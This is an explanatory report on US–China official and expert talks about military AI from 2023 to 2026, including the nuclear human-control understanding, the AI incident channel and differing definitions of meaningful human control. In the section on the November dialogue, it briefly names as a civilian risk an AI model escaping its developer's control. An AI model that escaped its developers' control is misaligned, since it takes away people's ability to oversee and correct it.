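# US–China talks on military AI since 2023: official dialogue, unofficial dialogue and the limits of non-binding results

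## Background: kinds of talks, kinds of promises and what counts as military AI

The United States and China have been discussing the military use of artificial intelligence (AI) since November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California. Military AI ranges from logistics and intelligence analysis to target selection, autonomous weapons and software that advises commanders. The two governments have announced several understandings. Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI, and in September the two sides agreed on a line of communication for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The two governments have signed no text with each other on military AI, and they have no agreed way to check whether either is doing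 what it said it would.

People who follow the talks disagree about what non-binding results are worth, partly because "talks," "agreement" and "commitment" can each mean several different things.

### Who is talking

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In track one talks, officials from each side speak for their governments and can commit them, within their instructions. Each government usually publishes some account of the meeting afterwards. Track one includes summits, meetings between serving military officers, and working groups, in which officials below ministerial level meet repeatedly on one subject.

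Track two meetings bring together scholars, think-tank researchers and retired officers, who cannot commit their governments and publish under their own names. One such dialogue, on AI and international security, began before the official talks. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count 14 rounds since October 2019 between their center at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Each side has released its own research reports, along with three on the meaning of AI terms. The format is attractive because experts can try out ideas that are too undeveloped for officials to propose. Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua researchers, suggests using it to work out which strategic systems besides nuclear weapons a promise of human control might cover.

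In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials attend in a private capacity alongside outside experts. They can report what they hear to their ministries, but nothing they say there binds anyone. The public learns little from these meetings because the organizers often release at most a note that names no speakers.

### What talks can produce

The results can be roughly ranked by strength. The weakest is an agreement to meet again, such as the one Xi and Trump reached in Beijing in May 2026.

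A readout is one government's own summary of a meeting, which the other side has not approved. After the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, each government issued its own. A readout can include both points the two sides accepted and statements one side made to the other, and a careless reader may mistake those statements for agreement.

In parallel statements, the two governments separately publish the same point in nearly the same words. The main example is the nuclear understanding of November 2024. The Arms Control Association's factsheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, reviewed in July 2026, gives the wording that Biden and Xi accepted: "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Because there is no common document, paraphrases vary. Sun describes a consensus that nuclear weapons are "always under human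 control," which could cover much more than the decision to use them. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a narrower promise that humans will make the final decision.

A joint statement removes that problem, because both governments negotiate a single text and publish it as their shared position. The nearest equivalent on military AI is a document with many other signatories. In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), 57 government representatives, including those of the United States and China, agreed on a "call to action," according to an account published for the American Society of International Law, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023). The text is mild,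 with signatories promising to continue a global dialogue and inviting states to write national strategies. China did not sign the fuller "Blueprint for Action" adopted at the next summit, in Seoul, as AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported.

A memorandum of understanding ranks above a joint statement. It is a signed document, often between ministries, that tends to cover working details. In 2014 the Pentagon and China's defense ministry signed one on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. A treaty ranks highest and creates duties under international law. New START, a treaty whose term ran to 2026, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

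### Binding, precise, verifiable

A promise can be legally binding, precise or verifiable without being all three. A higher place on the ladder therefore does not always mean a stronger promise, whether a treaty is being compared with a memorandum or a memorandum with a readout.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a treaty, and both the United States and China belong to it, but it has no inspection system. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies including those of both countries adopted in 2014, is non-binding, meaning that it creates no duty under international law, but it gives crews specific signals and radio phrases. The nuclear understanding of 2024 is weak on legal force, detail and verification. It is non-binding and one sentence long, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* concludes of such pledges generally that "there is no simple way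 to verify these commitments."

Verification means gathering evidence by which one side can judge whether the other is keeping a promise. Enforcement means imposing a penalty on a side that breaks it. Verification does not guarantee enforcement. New START was binding, set numerical limits and was backed by inspections. Even so, *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, an Arms Control Today interview with the American official Mallory Stewart, describes Washington pressing Russia to return to compliance. Enforcement also does not require a treaty. A government can respond to a broken spoken promise with sanctions if it is willing to bear the consequences.

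Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notifications and exchanges of information, lower the risk that one side misreads the other. They require no restraint and leave both sides free to build what they like. The AI incident channel of September 2026 is one such measure.

### Four military uses of AI

What a promise would have to cover depends on the use. Four of them dominate the discussion.

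The highest-stakes use of military AI is in nuclear command and control. This covers the people, procedures and systems through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. AI could be used well before any decision, for instance to search satellite and radar data for signs of a launch. A false warning that leaders have only minutes to judge would endanger both countries equally. Keeping a person in charge is a limited safeguard. The War on the Rocks article argues that operators may trust a system too readily, or distrust it and hesitate when speed matters, and either can skew a decision even when the software works as intended. A total ban looks unlikely, and Sun, who calls it unrealistic, wants both sides to consider the possible benefits of AI in nuclear systems as well. Without a ban, states would need to decide which steps must remain with a human, but *Pragmatic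 approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found that they had yet to do so.

The Department of Defense's directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Other governments define them differently, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. American and Chinese forces operate near each other in East Asia, and CNAS asks what happens when one country's autonomous drone ship collides with the other's. When crewed ships collide, each navy can at least question its own captain, but when both ships are drones, the two governments may not know at first whether an order, a malfunction or a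 provocation caused the collision.

Decision support is the least visible of the four and probably the most widespread. The software fuses intelligence, ranks possible targets or proposes a plan, and a human gives the order. The danger is automation bias, which Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, describe as trusting a machine too much and following its recommendations without thinking. Combat experience with decision support is also growing. CNAS reports that American forces have integrated AI into campaigns against Venezuela and Iran, and calls China's ambitions "clear but untested." Washington therefore has to guess how an unproven Chinese system would behave in a crisis.

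The line between decision support and autonomous weapons is not firm. Under the American directive, a weapon that finds, cues and prioritizes targets counts as only "semi-autonomous" as long as an operator decides which targets to select. An officer who approves a target list drawn up by software arguably meets that condition. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that such a chain of targeting software should be treated as a weapon system in its own right.

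Another category is AI-enabled cyber operations. Xiao Qian, of the same Tsinghua center as Sun, warns that AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws and makes sophisticated attacks easier to mount, and that two governments with so little trust in each other could easily mistake an incident for deliberate escalation. CNAS describes a similar case, in which an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities".

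### Where each government stood before Woodside

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomy in weapons since November 2012. China set out its position on military AI nine years later, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), dated 14 December. The ministry asked major countries to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" through AI. It said weapon systems "must be under human control," with efforts to ensure that humans can suspend them at any time. It also objected to "overstretching the notion of national security" and to man-made barriers in science and technology, so China's position on military AI included a complaint about technology restrictions from the start. The paper does not mention nuclear weapons by name. China submitted it to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional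 Weapons, the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. The state news agency Xinhua (2021) quoted the Chinese disarmament ambassador, Li Song, calling it China's first proposal to regulate military AI.

China's follow-up the next summer, *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), was more exact. It proposed sorting autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention for its entire task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. China suggested a legal ban on weapons with all five traits, modeled on the existing protocol against blinding lasers. Few militaries would want such a weapon, and one that could be switched off would fall outside the proposed ban. China would let each country choose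 its own measures for weapons that remain under human control.

Washington took nearly the opposite approach, with broad coverage but soft rules. On 25 January 2023, the Pentagon reissued its 2012 directive, which requires autonomous weapons to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This wording lets the Pentagon decide what is "appropriate" and avoids the word "control." The directive does not ban any type of weapon outright, but three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks by firing at equipment, such as incoming missiles, rather than people. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

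Three weeks later, on 16 February 2023, the State Department released its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit. This first version had twelve sets of practices. One, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, asked states to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. By the end of October, no state had publicly endorsed the declaration. The version that governments endorsed in November has ten measures and no sentence on nuclear use, as the text reproduced by Steene and Jenks shows. Steene, a Pentagon official who worked on the declaration, and Jenks stress that it adds no legal obligations and that it applies to decision support and even payroll software as well as weapons. By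 the week of the Woodside meeting, 45 countries had endorsed it. China was "notably absent," Wang wrote in the South China Morning Post's *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China*.

The two governments therefore came to Woodside with positions that overlapped less than their language suggested. The United States opposed a binding agreement on autonomous weapons and wanted states to follow good practice voluntarily across all military AI. China was open to a binding ban, but on a class of weapon so narrow that accepting the ban would mean giving up little. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the American declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years," though a treaty on China's terms would hardly have satisfied the campaign either.

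Most of this still stands. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from the State Council Information Office, repeats China's demand for human control over weapons. By May 2026, 54 countries besides the United States had backed the American declaration, according to CNAS. The sentence on nuclear weapons that was dropped from the declaration remains US policy. The Trump administration said in May 2026 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association.

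On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. He also rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI in national security, and accused unnamed competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight." In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline passed in early September, and no public report shows that the Pentagon had issued a new text by early December. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials were nonetheless already working to a timetable for the new command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed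 two months before.

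## The official AI talks from Woodside in 2023 to Shenzhen in 2026

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

On 11 November 2023, the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and in the control of nuclear warheads. Such a pledge would have been a big step, given how far apart the two governments' published positions were, but the presidents did not make it. They met on 15 November at a country estate in Woodside, south of San Francisco, where leaders were gathering for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The White House's readout gave the purpose as addressing the risks of advanced AI systems and improving their safety, and China's foreign ministry listed a government dialogue on AI among the results, but neither tied the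 talks to weapons.

The presidents also agreed to reopen contacts between their armed forces. Beijing had cut several of these in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The presidents approved AI talks and military contacts on the same day but on separate tracks, which have mostly stayed separate. It is unclear whether negotiators had dropped a draft pledge on weapons or the newspaper's sources had been too hopeful.

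The first session on AI took six months to arrange. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed a spring date with Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Bangkok in January 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced in Beijing in April that the talks would take place within weeks. On 2 May Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, told reporters that the United States, Britain and France had promised to leave decisions on nuclear use to humans, and he invited China and Russia to make the same promise.

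The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The agenda covered the risks of advanced AI and what each government was doing about them at home. American officials had said beforehand that US technology policy was not up for negotiation, but China raised it anyway. According to the foreign ministry's readout, China complained sternly about American restrictions on Chinese AI and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. The American readout recorded concern about the misuse of AI, including by China. Neither government announced a date for another session. After Sullivan visited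 Beijing in August, China said that a second round would follow at a suitable time, but none took place before the Biden administration left office.

The next result came when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, on the margins of the APEC summit. Both governments then published the understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, along with a looser sentence about developing military AI prudently and responsibly. The understanding covered half of what the South China Morning Post had predicted a year earlier, and was much weaker than a ban. Biden had two months left in office, so any follow-up would fall to Trump.

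The Lima understanding may have come out of the Geneva talks, or it may have come through Sullivan and Wang Yi, who were also talking throughout 2024. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, treats it as the product of Geneva. That is plausible, since Dean had publicly made the request less than two weeks before the delegations met, but neither Geneva readout mentions nuclear weapons.

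### A gap of more than two years, then Beijing

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks for two years after Geneva, according to aisafetychina. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and tariffs took up most of their diplomacy that year.

Trump and Xi met at an air base near Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. They settled a truce in the trade war, covering tariffs, rare earths, fentanyl and soybeans. AI came up briefly. In the Chinese account, Xi listed it among the fields where the two countries could cooperate, along with fighting money laundering, telephone fraud and infectious diseases. Trump told reporters afterwards that they had discussed Nvidia's chips. Neither government announced talks on AI, military or otherwise.

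Some of the pressure to restart the official talks came from Chinese experts. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving them. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference the next month. Neither was speaking for the government. The official newspaper People's Daily came closer to doing so when, just before Trump's visit to China in May, it listed AI safety alongside climate change as a challenge the two countries share.

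China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had a "constructive exchange" on AI during Trump's visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026 and agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments. It gave no details of the agenda or participants. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements, alongside the talks on trade and on investment. He said the aim was "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had described a broader aim, a "race to the top" on safety.

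Neither description was about armed forces. Both governments want to keep capable models away from terrorists, and doing so does not require either military to change anything. This may have made the subject an attractive place to start. The presidents also agreed in Beijing to build what China calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability." "Strategic stability" is a term from nuclear arms control, but the Chinese government uses it here for the whole relationship, including trade.

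Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, or by about 10 July. China never confirmed that timetable, and the first session came in late September, more than four months after the summit. Days before the session, Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the leaders had already discussed limits on AI in May without signing anything.

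### New York and Washington, September 2026

The session took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, as part of a round of trade talks. Bessent led the American team, which included the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's side of the trade negotiations, led the Chinese team. The Chinese state news agency's report, which China Daily ran as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), contained a single sentence on AI, at the end. *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026) quotes Bessent telling reporters that the officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing."

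Four days later, China's commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism," at its eighth round. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported his remarks, which also covered tariff cuts and planned councils on trade and investment. The dialogue was the first only under that mechanism, since diplomats had held the Geneva talks of 2024 in a different format. The ministry's description is the clearest official evidence that AI had moved from the diplomats to the trade negotiators.

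The American side went to New York with a proposal for a system to alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent focused on this proposal, and it became the main AI result of the state visit that followed.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September and held formal talks with Trump at the White House on the 24th. According to the Chinese account, reprinted in Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi described the two countries as major AI powers that compete but have more reason to cooperate. He proposed continuing the dialogue, working together against the misuse of AI and keeping the technology under human control. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking. The account contains no reference to military AI.

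After the talks ended, the US government released a fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's foreign ministry published its own one-page statement on Saturday, the day Xi landed back in Beijing. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), compared the two. Both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a further AI dialogue in November. The foreign ministry also said that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which is separate from the AI channel.

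By the American account, the two countries had now set up a "Super Intelligence" dialogue to discuss the technology's potential benefits and dangers. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but Trump uses it as a new name for AI in general. The fact sheet presented the change as agreed by both leaders, though Chinese statements still called the technology artificial intelligence. The dialogue therefore covers existing systems, or at least its published terms do not limit it to future ones.

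Those terms give little detail. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the fact sheet promises the next exchange by November but does not define an incident. Neither Stan nor Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, mentions a permanent chair, a list of ministries or a set of working groups. The dialogue is an official (track one) channel, but it is not yet clear whether it is a working group.

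AI was also a small part of the summit. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) lists other outcomes on tolls on international waterways, Iran's nuclear program and North Korea. The Associated Press judged that the visit had produced no major breakthroughs. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more positive and saw the new mechanisms as an attempt to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized" than the leaders' personal relationship.

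Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, then wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun took nearly the opposite position on 28 September. He said that China was ready to continue the dialogue with the United States, but called for the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, as reported in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). China had taken the same position in Geneva.

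### Shenzhen and the promised November session

Chinese negotiators regarded the September result as unfinished. One person involved in the talks told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the two sides planned to take up specific questions in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* listed three likely topics: how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a "major" one; which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government fails to report one; and how to place AI in a wider framework that gives other countries a voice. The third would be hard to reconcile with Kratsios's warning. All three concerned civilian risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control, and the commentary did not mention weapons.

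Bessent set out the American plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. Keeping human judgment in command could include military use, though he did not say so. According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carried Reuters' report of the speech, Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead.

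Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the end of the APEC summit there. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control." The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Yang and Wang's fuller Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), says Trump proposed more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence." Neither report mentions a promise about military AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two leaders differed in their approach to AI at the talks, and that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation.

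The military promise became public the next day, when Bessent, back in Washington, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. The Reuters report, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), cites no document. Bessent added that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. In one example of that competition, the Commerce Department had moved on the Monday before the summit to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

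Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026) reports that Trump told a White House press conference the same day that the two leaders had agreed to set safety rules for AI together. Sputnik is a Russian state agency and published the remark in Chinese translation, so the exact wording should be given little weight. If the report is right, Trump's account of the meeting differed from the one Treasury Secretary Bessent gave within a day of it, which was about humans in military decisions. Trump had also warned against regulation while in Shenzhen.

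The Shenzhen promise is therefore less well documented than the Lima understanding, for which both governments published the same point in 2024. One American official, Bessent, described the much wider 2026 promise in an interview, but the Chinese accounts of the meeting contain only a general statement about human control of AI. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, because China has said since 2021 that weapon systems must be under human control, but the public evidence that he did comes only from the American side.

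It is also unclear whether the dialogue session promised for November took place. On 24 November the Chinese business magazine Caixin published Gilad Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), on what the two governments should discuss next. Its photo caption still described the next dialogue as set for November. An editor may have reused an old line, so this is weak evidence that no session had happened by then. Neither Chinese report of the Shenzhen summit mentions a session. Bessent and He Lifeng were both in Shenzhen and could have talked there, and the two governments may count the presidents' exchange as the November session. As of early December there was no public record of a separate meeting, its participants or its results. The two governments have announced no agreement on any of the topics that Yuyuan Tantian named.

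The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce are on their agenda. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any result on AI would probably have to come from the two leaders' own meeting.

### The Treasury's lead and the absence of defense ministries

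Bessent has been the main American voice on the AI talks since May 2026. He announced their purpose after the Beijing summit, led the New York session, pressed for the incident channel and disclosed the military promise. In 2024, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. China has made a similar change, replacing a foreign ministry department head with a vice-premier responsible for the economy, although the foreign ministry still speaks publicly about the dialogue.

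The arrangement has the advantage that Bessent and He Lifeng already had a working channel and hold higher rank than the officials who met in Geneva. But it also ties AI to the trade talks, so a breakdown over tariffs could end the AI dialogue too. A Treasury secretary also has no authority over how American forces use AI. For the Shenzhen promise to change anything in practice, the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army would have to turn it into orders and procedures.

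Neither military has a known part in the dialogue. Accounts of the New York session name only economic officials. China's lists of attendees at the Washington and Shenzhen talks include Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Cai Qi, a senior aide to Xi, but no defense minister. Both lists end with "and others," so a military officer may have attended. The planned memorandum on crisis communications involves the two militaries, but the governments announced it separately from the AI dialogue, much as they had kept AI and military contacts apart at Woodside.

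| Meeting | Form of outcome | Military content | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, 15 November 2023 | Agreement to hold AI talks, in separate readouts | None in the AI item; military contacts to resume separately | Geneva talks six months later |
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Two readouts | No announced result | No second round under Biden |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Parallel statements | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; prudence in military AI | No official AI talks for 22 months |
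| Busan, 30 October 2025 | AI named in the Chinese readout as a field for cooperation | None | None until May 2026 |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Agreement to start an AI dialogue | None announced | New York session in September |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | First AI session within the trade talks | None announced | Incident channel agreed in Washington |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Separate statements on the dialogue and the AI incident channel | Memorandum on military crisis communications planned separately | November session unconfirmed |
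| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Chinese readout; Bessent's spoken account the next day | Humans in military decisions that use AI, by the American account only | Leaders expected to meet in Miami in mid-December |

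## The unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts

American and Chinese experts kept meeting while the official talks lapsed for more than two years. They discussed weapons, which the officials mostly did not. The participants included retired officers, former defense officials and professors from military universities. Some of them say their work prepared the way for promises the presidents later made, though the evidence for this is weaker than the timing suggests.

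### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue works

The best-documented series grew out of a session on AI governance that Tsinghua University held at its World Peace Forum in July 2019. Afterwards Brookings approached Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), about holding talks on AI and national security. The first round took place that October. Xiao Qian gave this account at a webinar transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). At the same webinar, Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, said the organizers feared an arms race between two governments that barely communicated about AI. They hoped that norms worked out between the two countries would later spread to others.

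According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the Berggruen Institute in Los Angeles and the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest have paid for the talks. The teams meet in third countries, recently in Munich, Bali and Dubai, and met online during the pandemic. A round usually lasts two days and brings together 30 to 40 people.

Each institution assembles its own team. Xiao described a pool of about 30 Chinese experts who contribute even when they miss a round and who meet among themselves between rounds. The Chinese team list in Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified." Colin Kahl, who was under secretary of defense for policy under Biden, has led the American side. The Chinese side of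 the glossary group includes two retired senior colonels and two professors from the People's Liberation Army's National University of Defense Technology. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that a researcher from the Pentagon's National Defense University helped run a session at the Bali round. Because some participants are on military payrolls, the talks come close to Track 1.5.

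The teams agreed at the start to keep the talks private and published nothing about them for the first few years. CISS now posts summaries that name speakers and topics but attribute opinions only to "participating experts." Meserole thought this privacy, together with dinners and side conversations, built enough trust to keep the group going through the pandemic.

Before the early rounds, each side circulated memos. Meserole found the memos on how AI systems fail the most useful. If American planners believe that Chinese engineers do not understand these failures and will field unsafe systems, they have a reason to cut corners themselves, and Chinese planners can reason the same way about Americans. The memos weakened that argument by showing that both teams knew the dangers, but they could not show that the people buying weapons for either military knew them too.

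The teams also work through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote the first scenarios as short hypotheticals, such as an accident with an AI-enabled conventional weapon. She left out which country was responsible so that both teams would treat the accident as their problem. Later the experts played in mixed teams. The two sides have taken turns writing scenarios, and Schneider said that their choices revealed what each feared most. At the Munich round of February 2025, the exercise dealt with AI in command systems, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025). Nine months later in Dubai, the scenarios were about non-state actors and AI systems that behave inconsistently, as described in Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The agenda has shifted from weapons toward loss of control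 over AI in general, but it still included nuclear security at the latest round, in February 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026).

After the Lima meeting, members of both teams set out proposals in a joint article, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings opens it with a framework that divides an AI crisis into four phases: a fault or decision that starts it, a military action, the effects and the response. In his reply, Kahl suggests that the two governments promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and control. Unlike the Lima understanding, which concerns each country's own decisions, this pledge would restrict what each does to the other. Kahl also wants a human to authorize any use of weapons when the two militaries meet in peacetime, and wants the two sides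 to give advance notice of exercises with drone swarms.

Neither Chinese contributor discusses the nuclear pledge, though Sun Chenghao raises a problem that would affect it. Many missiles, bombers and communications satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack on a satellite that carries ordinary military traffic could break the pledge by accident. Sun also wants evidence that human control is more than a formality. Xiao writes mostly about mistrust and lists American technology restrictions among its causes.

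### One glossary in two versions

The teams found early that they used the same words for different things, and decided to compile definitions. CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and by CISS's count they reached a "joint interpretation" of 25. The result, published in August 2024, was two glossaries, one written by each team, though China Daily described it as a shared glossary.

The American and Chinese experts define "meaningful human control" differently. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) lists three components. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure that their action is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, must make their control effective. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms*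 (2024) notes that the phrase is not an official military term. It interprets the phrase to mean that humans confirm the critical steps, such as verifying a target and launching a strike, instead of relying entirely on the judgment of sensors or weapons.

Suppose a commander sends a drone into an area that contains only enemy radars, and the drone picks one and attacks it without checking back. If the commander knows the area and understands the drone, and the drone is well tested, this arguably meets the American definition. It fails the Chinese one because nobody confirmed the target before the strike. Now suppose an operator has to approve every strike, but gets only five seconds and a red box on a screen. The operator confirms each strike, as the Chinese definition requires, but lacks the information that the American one requires. Two governments could therefore both promise meaningful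 human control, and each could accuse the other of breaking that promise the first time the other fired such a weapon.

The Chinese glossary uses "human control" as another name for "controllability," which requires that humans be able to supervise, suspend or terminate what a system does. A radar-hunting drone with a recall switch might pass this test but still fail the one for meaningful human control.

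Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who worked on the project, said its purpose was "understanding why we define things differently."

The glossaries are also relevant to a common objection to these talks, that Chinese participants have little freedom to depart from official positions. The Chinese entry on autonomous weapons largely reproduces Beijing's 2022 working paper, but this proves little, because the American entry copies the Pentagon's directive and the teams had agreed to start from official documents. Where China had no official term, its experts wrote their own definition, which requires more than the 2022 paper's condition that acceptable weapons allow human intervention at any time. Chinese experts also disagree in public about technology. At the webinar, Lu Chuanying doubted that current methods would lead to AI that matches human abilities in all areas, and Xiao replied that some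 Chinese scientists firmly believe they will. Chinese experts seem to have the most freedom where their government has not yet taken a position.

Both teams have since turned to AI risk. They exchanged 20 terms in Munich in February 2025, and each team defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

### The Thailand meeting and the standards for testing

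Another group met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official Geneva talks. For *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, DefenseScoop interviewed two of the Americans: Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who asked not to be named.

The article does not name the organizer, but there are clues in two documents. Shanahan said that when he joined, around 2020, the group was working on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organization in Geneva, has published a draft code based on two years of consultation among Chinese, American and other experts. In Thailand the Americans hoped to finish standards for testing military AI, and a white paper on that subject appeared in December. INHR, another Geneva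 organization, hosts the full text. Judging by their subjects and participants, both documents probably came from this series of talks.

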